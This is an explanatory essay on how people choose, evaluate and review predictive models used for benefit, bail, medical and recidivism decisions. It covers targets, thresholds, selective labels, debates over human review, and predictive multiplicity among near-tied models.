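# Human review of model choice in large-scale decisions made from predictive models

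## How a predictive model becomes a decision about a population

A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning procedure that uses data about a person to estimate something unknown, such as whether they will repay a loan or whether their benefit claim contains an error. Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers use these estimates to decide whom to investigate, treat, fund or refuse. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists lending, hiring, pretrial detention, child-maltreatment screening and welfare eligibility among the uses.

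Before a model scores anyone, people make choices that determine what the scores mean and what happens to the people scored. Typically they compare several candidate models, rank them by a measure such as accuracy on past cases, and deploy the top one. The term "model choice" covers that selection as well as the choice of the outcome to predict, the data, the ranking measure, and the score at which a person's treatment changes.

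### The decision, the target and the data

The process starts with a decision that somebody wants to make better or more cheaply. Legislators and senior managers usually define this decision, often before any data scientist joins. Mitchell and colleagues divide this step into a goal, a population and a set of available actions, and they observe that technical work tends to take all three as given. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal that the list of actions was too short. For example, research on US pretrial hearings often considers only two actions, release and detention. A court that could also send text reminders of hearing dates, or pay for transport and childcare, might respond to the same risk score by helping the person get to court.

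The next step is choosing the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Agencies rarely have a record of exactly what they care about, so someone picks a stand-in. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* contrasts this with older policy-making, in which officials debated the criteria for a decision and how much weight to give each. With a learned rule, the data largely determine the weights, and the target is most of what remains to debate. This can be an improvement because it makes the goal explicit, but whether it is depends on who takes part in the debate.

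Often only the technical team decides what a model will predict. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they improvised a good deal with the data they had. One of them, who was predicting complications of diabetes, started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. (The project was a demonstration of a method, and the interviewee would have worried more about the switch in a clinic.) Several interviewees kept hard cut-offs for predictive performance, while many were flexible about validity, meaning whether the target measures what it should. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how common this is. Guerdan and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that performance, unlike validity, comes as a single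 number.

*Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, argues that what a model should predict is often a policy choice, which developers should not make alone. It cites research on US tax audits in which predicting how much income a person misreported, instead of how likely they were to misreport it, spread audits much more equitably without any added fairness rule. Hospitals have had the same problem with models that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need.

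The team trains the model mostly on records that the organisation already keeps, so earlier officials' decisions determine much of what the data includes. A lender, for example, learns about repayment only from people who got loans. Mitchell and colleagues call this problem "selective labels". A benefit agency has the same problem because it knows the truth only about claims that an officer chose to check. The team can leave out unchecked claims, which assumes that the checked ones resemble the rest, or it can count unchecked claims as correct, which teaches the model to miss whatever the officers missed.

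One of the healthcare data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem with a model for coeliac disease. The model predicted test results well, but the data scientist realised that everyone with a test result had already looked ill to a doctor, whereas the clinic meant to use the model on all its patients. The model's accuracy had not revealed this problem. The team found no workaround and dropped the project.

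### The candidates and the measure that ranks them

Data scientists or an outside supplier then build the candidate models. Many organisations only buy models, and *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems, which is one reason so many share the same ones. Choosing a different candidate changes who gets which score. Mitchell and colleagues point out that person A can score above person B with one set of input variables and below with another. This can happen even when the candidates have almost equal overall accuracy.

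Ranking the candidate models requires a performance measure, which the same technical team usually picks. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, analysed 37 official UK and EU guidance documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing but leave important choices about measures and acceptable scores to suppliers and public bodies.

The measure used to compare models can matter a great deal. A director of data science told Guerdan and colleagues about an essay-marking tool for schools. The team had adopted the most prominent measure in the research literature, but the model that did best on it almost never gave the top mark. Some students rewrote their essays dozens of times trying to get a perfect score, and the team eventually changed the measure.

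### One million benefit claims

An invented example illustrates the common measures. An agency receives 1,000,000 benefit claims, of which 10,000 are wrong. Its model flags 50,000 claims for investigation, and 6,000 of these are wrong. The other 44,000 flagged claims are correct, so they are false positives. The 4,000 wrong claims that the model does not flag are false negatives. The remaining 946,000 claims are correct and not flagged.

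Accuracy is the share of all claims that the model sorts correctly, here 952,000 out of 1,000,000, or 95.2%. A model that flagged no claims would score 99%, because 99% of claims are correct, so ranking by accuracy would put the useless model first. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns of the same problem in screening for rare conditions.

Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 6,000 out of 50,000, or 12%, so an investigator will find nothing wrong in 88 of every 100 flagged files. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of wrong claims that the model flags, and here it is 60%.

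A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, among claims to which it gives a 12% chance of being wrong, about 12 in 100 are wrong. If the model were poorly calibrated and gave the 50,000 flagged claims an average probability of 40%, the agency would expect 20,000 wrong claims but find 6,000.

A model can rank claims well even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. The AUROC, a popular performance measure, depends only on the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but even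 a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. An agency that only wants to sort files, worst first, can use a badly calibrated model that ranks well, but an agency that acts whenever the probability passes a fixed level needs well-calibrated probabilities.

### The threshold

The threshold is the score above which the agency treats a claim differently. Moving it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In the table below, the middle row is the example used so far, and the other two rows show a stricter and a looser threshold on the same model. All the figures are invented.

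| Threshold | Claims flagged | Wrong claims caught | Wrong claims missed | Correct claims flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 25% | 98.5% |
| Middle | 50,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 44,000 | 12% | 95.2% |
| Low | 150,000 | 8,500 | 1,500 | 141,500 | 5.7% | 85.7% |

The best row in the table depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless investigation, which the table doesn't show. Van Calster and colleagues argue that in medicine the threshold should be based on medical consequences, not a statistical optimum. For the tumour model, experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. The researchers consulted clinicians from different countries, who gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

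If catching a wrong claim does *B* units of good and investigating a correct one does *H* units of harm, the choice to investigate depends on the probability *p* that the claim is wrong. An investigation is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*). If *B* is nine times *H*, the threshold is 10%.

If the agency values a caught error at nine needless investigations, the high threshold in the table is the best of the three. With nine points for each wrong claim caught and one point subtracted for each correct claim flagged, the high threshold scores 15,000, the middle one 10,000 and the low one minus 65,000. At the middle threshold, 12% of all flags are right, which is above the 10% needed to break even. It still scores lower than the high threshold because only 3,500 of the 40,000 flags it adds, or 8.75%, are right. If the agency values a caught error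 at nineteen needless investigations, the same model's scores become 40,000, 70,000 and 20,000, and the middle threshold scores highest. In practice a technical team may well set this ratio by default, though it is a value judgement that belongs to whoever answers for the benefit system.

### The decision policy and deployment

A score affects people only through a decision policy, which attaches an action to it. Managers and lawyers usually write the policy, within a budget. For the 44,000 people with correct claims, a flag might mean a short phone call or weeks without income while the agency suspends payment. Every measure of the model's performance would be the same in both cases. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that unfairness arises from the decision about how to use an estimate, not from the estimate itself, and that the two roles in its title should therefore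 be separate.

Agencies often select cases by capacity instead of setting a score threshold. An agency with staff for 50,000 investigations investigates the 50,000 cases with the highest scores. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues say such rules reflect limited staff and money in the public sector. The cut-off then moves with the budget, regardless of how much harm a needless investigation does.

The form of the rule also determines who goes without when resources run short. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares a strict ranking, which serves the highest category in full before the next one gets anything, with a weighted rule that gives each category a fixed share. If 1,000 people apply for 250 housing places, and 200 are in high need, 300 in medium need and 500 in low need, strict ranking houses everyone in high need, one in six of those in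 medium need and nobody in low need. A weighted rule that reserves 50%, 30% and 20% of the places for the three groups gives their members chances of 62.5%, 25% and 10%.

If the number of places is cut to 150, the medium group's chance under strict ranking falls from one in six to zero, while the high group still has a 75% chance. Under the weighted rule, every group's chance falls by the same proportion. Moon and Guha prove more generally that under strict ranking, relative gaps between groups can grow without limit as resources shrink. Their model is deliberately simple and does not settle which rule is better, since the weighted rule leaves 75 people in high need without a place even when 250 places are available.

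Operational managers, IT staff and the people who will act on the scores become involved at deployment. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a committee that oversees this step at UW Health, a US health system. The committee's principles call for testing each model on UW Health's own data, having a clinician review the target, and considering practical matters such as how often the model will raise an alarm.

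Small technical details can greatly change the share of outputs sent to a person. Yorke set up one language model in eight ways to sort parliamentary questions by topic, and each time applied the rule that any output with a confidence score below 0.99 goes to a person. The share sent to a person ranged from 0.9% to 41%. Part of the spread may come from how the scores were extracted, since in some set-ups the procedure could read the score before the model had reached its final answer. An agency that copied the rule without checking would have the same problem.

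Conditions also change after launch. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of a model that becomes worse at predicting who will stay unemployed because it was trained on an older labour market. The usual remedy is to retrain on new data, but this can backfire when the model has shaped those data. Police who patrol where a model predicts crime make more arrests there, and those arrests then appear to confirm the prediction.

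### One error, many people

Suppose 200 officers decided the million claims without a model, 5,000 each. If one officer misunderstands the rules on seasonal earnings, the mistake affects at most 5,000 claims, and a claimant may well get a different officer next year. A model with the same fault applies it to every seasonal worker in the country, at every renewal. Different officers will make different mistakes, but they will also treat identical claims differently, which *When is automated decision making legitimate?* counts as a form of arbitrariness in its own right.

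Similar effects can appear across organisations that share a model, training data or a base model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found on standard fairness datasets that when decision-makers share training data, bad outcomes fall more consistently on the same individuals. Sharing a general-purpose base model gave mixed results. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one of them than the alternatives.

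Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics have overstated the danger of relying on a single algorithm. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared hiring algorithm leaves the same number of people without work as many different algorithms would. They accept that a single algorithm loses the "wisdom of crowds" unless it combines the algorithms it replaces, but add that discrimination may be easier to detect when only one ranking produces the outcomes.

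The argument about fixed numbers applies to an agency that always investigates 50,000 claims, because a faulty model changes who is investigated but not how many people are. It doesn't apply to an agency that acts on every claim above a fixed score, because a fault can also change the total. Easier detection helps only if somebody examines the model as a whole.

### Model review and case review

In model review, people examine the choice of model and the decision policy, before launch and during use. In case review, people examine the model's output for one person, before or after a decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI* between real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, and systemic oversight, as when a designer monitors results over many patients and eventually retrains the system.

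In the benefits example, a case reviewer opens the 50,000 flagged files and, at best, clears the 44,000 claims that are correct. The reviewer never sees the 4,000 wrong claims that the model missed, which are about one in every 240 of the 950,000 unflagged claims. The reviewer also can't tell from a single file that the threshold is too low or that the target is a poor proxy. A model reviewer can ask about the missed claims, the threshold and the target, but will not notice that one claimant's payslip was misread.

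Most rules and experiments concern case review. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, and uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a specific prediction, such as a judge's decision on whether to follow a risk score. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that people can oversee a system when they design it, while it runs or when they inspect it later, but finds that work on oversight interfaces has mostly dealt with people making decisions with a model's help. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes much of the empirical work as controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Far less is known about how well people judge a target, a ranking or a threshold.

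## Four views of what people should review

Researchers disagree about what people should review when an agency has a model that predicts fairly well. Some want reviewers to leave individual scores alone, while others want a person involved in every decision. A third group would have people review the agency's choice of model instead, and a fourth doubts that many such decisions should rest on predictions about individuals.

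### A validated ranking should usually prevail

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for this view in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked only whether a professional or a formula predicts better when both have the same facts about a person. "Clinical" prediction here means any judgement people reach informally in their heads, whether they are doctors or parole board members.

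*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an early study, from 1941, of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Wittman scored patients on a scale of 30 items and chose the weights by judgement. Across 343 patients, the scale predicted the outcome correctly about 81% of the time, compared with about 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists. Some of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions, such as whether a patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character. People could evidently supply useful observations, but the scale was better at combining them.

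Grove and Meehl eventually had 136 studies of this kind. The formula did clearly better in 64 of them, the professionals in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. A clear difference meant a gap about as large as 50% versus 60% correct. In most of the studies the professionals had more information than the formula, and their training and experience made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

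*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for this. Suppose a forecaster assigns the same probability *p* to everyone in a group whose recorded data are identical, and the outcome occurs for a share *q* of them. If the penalty for each forecast is the squared distance between *p* and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), the average penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Nobody can reduce the second term without new data. The first term is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast is the group's rate, and past cases give a good estimate of that rate as long as the future resembles the past.

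For example, if 12% of the benefit claims in such a group are wrong, a forecast of 12% for every claim has an average penalty of 0.106. An officer with no further information might feel that half the claims look fine and half look suspicious, and forecast 5% for the first half and 30% for the second, which would raise the average penalty to 0.124. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found signs of this problem in US bail hearings. They trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

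Meehl accepted that people sometimes know a relevant fact that isn't in the formula. In Meehl's example, a table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. Meehl allowed such exceptions on the condition that somebody counts how often people are right when they announce one, and stops listening to them if the table does better. Grove and Meehl think this takes little effort, since a supervised clerk can tally hits and misses until a few hundred cases have accumulated. On this view, people should review the success rates of the formula and of those who override it.

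Recht objects that the contest is unfair, because a statistical rule wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" and points out that a doctor or judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out. Grove and Meehl answer a related complaint, that averages are irrelevant to a unique person. They imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and one with five. The odds matter even though the prisoner will play only once.

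This seems right about prediction, but it doesn't address Recht's point about what the score leaves out. Someone still has to decide what the score should include. Meehl's evidence also compares formulas with people, so an agency can't use it to choose among ten formulas.

### A person should stand behind each decision

The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Recht quotes, wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. The revolver example answers this well. A better case for human decisions starts from information missing from the file and from what an institution owes the people it judges. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives several such reasons, though it doesn't conclude that a person must make every decision.

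One reason is that software can use only the facts its designers made room for, while a person can consider context and ask what a question was for. The chapter describes an automated system in the US that decided who qualified for a state-funded caregiver. One of its questions was whether the applicant had any foot problems. An assessor answered no for one applicant because that person was an amputee.

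People also need a way to object. A loan applicant can tell a loan officer that the credit file contains a mistake, but an online form may have no place to say so. Applicants also know whom to hold responsible when an official decides, but may not know when software does. Hearing people before acting against them also shows respect, even if it never makes a decision more accurate. A hearing matters most when the government decides, because someone the benefit agency refuses can't apply to another one.

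The best objection to human review is that people may be bad at it. Green reviews the research and finds that people tend to accept an algorithm's wrong predictions and override its correct ones (a later section describes the experiments). A rule requiring a human decision-maker can therefore make a poor algorithm look safe.

Green also finds the legal reasoning circular. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, the court's reassurance that the sentence would be the same without it no longer holds.

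Defenders of human decisions can reply that this evidence is mainly about people judging whether a prediction is right. A hearing at which a claimant produces a missing payslip is different because it adds information that neither the model nor the reviewer had. This resembles the broken-leg case, except that the affected person supplies the missing fact. The reply is a good argument for a real hearing before someone loses money or liberty, but a much weaker one for requiring an officer to sign off each of 50,000 flagged files. Appeals after the decision protect people less because, as Green notes, many lack the means or knowledge to use them, and the harm has already begun.

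### Institutions should review the model and its justification

Green himself proposes moving the main scrutiny from the person using the algorithm to the agency that chose it, partly because of who gets blamed when it fails. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use the system.

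Under the proposal, an agency could use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions only after it had passed two stages. In the first, the agency must write a report to justify the algorithm and check for "red lines", uses that no level of accuracy would make acceptable. Green's examples are police facial recognition and predictive policing, which many scholars and campaigners want to ban.

The agency then considers how much the decision depends on discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. Trustworthiness requires rigorous tests on the specific task, a valid measure of the outcome, and openness about the code and data. Green combines the two considerations roughly as follows.

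| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or nearly so | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people are to oversee the algorithm or use its advice, the agency must also show that this arrangement works, not just that the algorithm is accurate. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with laypeople, followed by experiments with the practitioners who would use the tool. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

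In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public report and meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the US "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

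Coston and Kawakami (2022) have a similar aim in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They use validity theory to write questions about whether a predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it.

A defender of statistical prediction would object that Green puts the burden of proof only on statistical methods. Grove and Meehl made the same objection to a milder demand, that a clinic should validate someone else's formula before using it. They found it strange that professionals would insist on this while making grave decisions every day from anecdotal experience. Under Green's proposal, officers whose error rates nobody has measured would likewise keep making decisions while the agency wrote its report.

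Green answers that an agency can reject an algorithm without keeping its current practice, since other reforms are available. The proposal also contains a better answer. Its first stage would test the officers too, because an agency can't show that an algorithm improves their decisions without finding out how good those decisions are now.

A harder problem is that Green rejects case review on experimental evidence but supports institutional review mostly by argument and by analogy with existing procedures. Green calls robust public participation "an open challenge". A city council might well approve a model with a badly chosen target.

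### Some decisions should not rest on predictions about individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to "predictive optimization" as a whole, which they define as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. The term excludes software that applies a hand-written eligibility rule. The benefits model in the previous section is a borderline case, because a claim is already right or wrong when the model scores it.

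Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and picked eight with serious consequences. These include COMPAS and a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to help decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. They checked each system against seven objections. Several concern problems from the previous section, such as poor targets and unrepresentative data. Others are that social outcomes are hard to predict, people game the inputs, and a proper appeals process uses up the promised savings. Another rests on a theorem that a calibrated algorithm generally can't give two groups equal false positive rates if their underlying rates of the outcome differ.

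The most important objection here is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose one student has an 80% chance of dropping out because the family is moving to another city, and tutoring would reduce it to 78%. Another has a 40% chance because of poor grades, and tutoring would reduce it to 15%. If students are ranked by risk, the first gets the tutor. Yet even if every probability is correct, tutoring 100 students like the first would prevent only 2 dropouts on average, compared with 25 for 100 students like the second.

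Wang and colleagues report that all seven objections apply to all eight systems. However, they rate the evidence as only partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of objection and system, including all seven for a life insurance model. They attribute this largely to company secrecy and a lack of research, which is plausible, but the case is still much stronger for COMPAS and the Allegheny tool than for the other six.

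They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers must justify them and critics need not prove harm each time. In the abstract of the journal version (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), they drop that phrase and say that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". But they have little objection to a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday, and they ask for more justification when the consequences are severe or the person has no alternative.

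Their suggested replacements include a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and categories that the public can understand and debate. US states used categories to allocate the first Covid-19 vaccines. Healthcare workers went near the front partly because they had taken risks for others, a reason that a ranking by risk of death would have left out.

The main objection comes from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of decision. Someone who pays for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain. They argue that many policy problems are like the umbrella decision. One of their examples is hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who will die within months of the operation.

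Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real problem in which an agency could choose the best intervention without causal knowledge. In the surgery example, the model predicts who will die, but not who will benefit most. They also quote the example's estimate that replacing the riskiest 10% of patients would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, or nearly four for each futile operation averted.

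On these figures, the prediction could still be useful, depending on how bad a delay is compared with a futile operation. Weighing those harms is the same kind of judgement as setting a threshold. Wang and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that the patients affected should help make that judgement.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a hearing is worth if it doesn't improve accuracy. Much of the rest depends on facts that researchers can investigate.

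One question is whether ranking models by accuracy settles which one to use. Using the top-ranked model makes most sense if it is clearly better than the others. Grove and Meehl themselves report that formulas with equal or even randomly scrambled weights do remarkably well. If many candidates are about equally accurate, someone has to choose between them on other grounds, and Green's institutions have more to review.

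The promised gains may also be smaller than they look. As Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) note in the published version of the bail study, crime outcomes exist only for released defendants, a problem called selective labels. Any estimate of what an algorithm would have achieved therefore needs assumptions about the defendants who were detained. If those assumptions are optimistic, Meehl's side is weaker and the case for requiring evidence before adoption is stronger.

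Meehl and Green both doubt that people reliably catch a model's errors in individual cases. Meehl would tell the reviewer to trust the formula unless the reviewer has a better record, whereas Green would tell the agency to improve the algorithm or stop using it. Evidence that reviewers do catch errors, perhaps when they have information the model lacks, would weaken both positions and strengthen the case for having a person review each decision.

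Finally, better predictions may not lead to better outcomes. Grove and Meehl argue that anyone who chooses an intervention is already predicting that it will help. Wang and colleagues could agree but still object that a risk score is a different prediction, because it estimates what will happen under existing practice. The decision can even cause the outcome. For example, a high risk score can lead to higher bail, which can itself make reoffending more likely. To find out whether a model helps, an agency has to compare people's outcomes with and without it.

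## Why the top of a model ranking is often a near-tie

An organisation that ranks candidate models by accuracy often finds several almost level at the top. The leader may be ahead only because of which cases happened to be in the test data. Even models that are equally accurate can be wrong about different people, so the choice between them affects whom the organisation investigates or refuses.

### Equal accuracy, different people

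Suppose two models each make the right yes-or-no prediction for 900 of 1,000 people. If both are wrong about the same 100 people, they agree about everyone. If they have no errors in common, they disagree about 200 people, because each is right about the 100 the other gets wrong. The number of people two models disagree about can never be more than their total number of errors.

In the benefits example, the model at the middle threshold flagged 50,000 of a million claims and caught 6,000 of the 10,000 wrong ones. A second model could have the same accuracy, precision and recall but flag an almost entirely different list. The two lists would share at least 2,000 wrong claims, because any two sets of 6,000 drawn from the same 10,000 must overlap by at least that much. The other 48,000 claims on each list could all be different, so 48,000 of the 50,000 investigations could depend on which model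 the agency picked.

Real models overlap far more than this because they are trained on the same records and tend to get the same cases wrong, but they rarely match completely. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models trained on identical data can often disagree if the training involves chance and the type of model is not "convex" (roughly, blending two models of that type can give something that isn't of that type). This is true of neural networks, whose training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to different finished models.

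Statisticians have known about the problem for decades. Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect in a 2001 article, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, after the Kurosawa film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. His example was a regression with five of 30 possible variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually fit almost as well as the best one. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, trace the observation to a 1989 book by McCullagh and Nelder. D'Amour and colleagues later studied it under the name "underspecification" and showed that models with nearly the same test scores can behave very differently when conditions change, for example when a clinic uses a different type of camera.

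### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set is the group of models that are about as good as the best one. Let *L*(*f*) be the error of a model *f*, and let *f*\* be the model with the lowest error in some class, such as all linear scoring rules. The set contains every model *f* in that class for which

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε*

where *ε* is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model has an error of 10% and *ε* is one percentage point, the set includes every model in the class with an error of up to 11%. Researchers can list the whole set only for simple classes, such as small decision trees. Otherwise they have to sample from it or search it for models of a particular kind.

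Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when models in the set give different predictions for the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) proposes two measures of it, which both compare other models in the set with a baseline model such as *f*\*. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one other model gives a different prediction from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the organisation replaced the baseline with one other model from the set.

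Discrepancy and ambiguity can differ widely. If ten models are each wrong about a different 100 of the 1,000 people, any two of them disagree about 200 people, so the discrepancy is 20%. But exactly one model is wrong about each person, so nobody gets the same prediction from all ten, and the ambiguity is 100%. An agency considering replacing its model needs to know the discrepancy, while ambiguity matters more to a claimant who wants to know whether some equally good model would have cleared them.

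Marx and colleagues applied the measures to records of defendants scored by COMPAS, the US risk tool from the *Loomis* case. According to the summary in *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020), a competing model with 1% less accuracy could change over 17% of the predictions, and 44% of the predictions depended on the choice of model. Such figures are not always comparable across papers because definitions differ. For example, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses "ambiguity" for the average disagreement with the baseline, which is usually a much smaller number.

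### How much a small lead means

Accuracy on test data is only an estimate, because the test cases are a sample of the people the model will be used on. Suppose model A gets 85.3% of 10,000 test cases right and model B gets 85.0%, a lead of 30 cases. Cases that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. If the models disagree on 800 cases, A must have been right on 415 and B on 385.

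If the two models were equally good, each of those 800 cases would be like a coin toss. The gap between heads and tails in 800 tosses has a standard error of √800, or about 28, so a lead of 30 is about one standard error. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about three times in ten. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

The same lead would be much more convincing if the models disagreed on only 100 cases. The better model would then be right on 65 of them and the other on 35, a difference of three standard errors. To tell whether a lead is real, an agency therefore needs to know how often the models disagree as well as how accurate each one is. If they disagree on 8% of cases, as in the first example, the agency would need about 36,000 test cases before a lead of 0.3 percentage points reached two standard errors.

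Even a real lead of that size may matter less than the disagreement. Choosing A over B would give three more correct predictions per 1,000 people, but 80 of those 1,000 would get a different prediction. (With many candidates, the leader's own score is also likely to be too high, as the next section explains.)

### Medical images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, looked for near-ties among models trained on five sets of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each set, they trained 50 copies of each of four neural network designs, changing only the random starting values of the last layer, for a total of 1,000 models. They counted a model as tied with the best of the 50 copies of its design trained on the same images if the 95% confidence intervals for the two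 error rates overlapped.

By this test, 998 of the 1,000 models were tied with the best. The copy for which the researchers had tuned the training settings did not stand out. Scores on the validation images, which developers normally use to pick a model, poorly predicted scores on the test images.

However, the test readily counts models as tied. The breast ultrasound test set has only 156 images. For one design, the best model had an error rate of about 7%, and another model would have needed an error rate of about 18% to count as worse. Few doctors would consider those two models equally good, but there were too few images to tell them apart.

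Lockfisch and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, which can detect smaller differences because it compares the models image by image. By this test, between 12% and 98% of the other copies were statistically indistinguishable from the best one on the test images, depending on the images and the design.

The share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Much of this range reflects accuracy. The blood-cell models were right about 99% of the time, which left little room for disagreement, while the ultrasound models were right about 88% of the time. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that two independently trained models should disagree about as often as either is wrong, provided the models as a group are well calibrated. Two models with 10% error would then disagree on about 100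 people in 1,000, half the worst case.

Results from a further 500 models supported this explanation. Replacing a small network with a larger version of the same design raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on both the retinal scans and the breast ultrasound. The share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points respectively. On the other three sets, the larger network was hardly more accurate and overall agreement barely changed, but about 5% of the chest X-rays still switched between full agreement and disagreement, or between right and wrong.

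Predictions can also be wrong when all the copies agree. The copies all misread some images in the same way, and a reviewer who looked only at disputed images would never see those errors. Lockfisch and colleagues did not test whether the conflicting diagnoses would have changed anyone's treatment.

### Reoffending in Catalonia

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement than the worst case allows. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will commit another crime and return to prison within five years of release. They used records of releases since 2010 to build new scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for facts about the prisoner, and tested these systems on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

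RisCanvi, the old tool, was right about 71.5% of the test group, compared with 64.6% for a typical new scoring system, so choosing by accuracy would have meant keeping it. But RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who returned to prison, while the new system missed 17%. Like the benefits model that flags no claims, RisCanvi scored well by predicting that almost nobody would return.

The new system's closer rival was CatBoost, a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended. Singh and Castillo compared the two by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates among people who returned and people who did not. CatBoost scored 70.7% and the scoring system 70.0%. However, the largest gap in false positive rates between demographic groups was 11.4 percentage points for CatBoost and only 2.5 for the scoring system. A near-tie like this lets an organisation choose the simpler or fairer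 model while giving up almost no accuracy.

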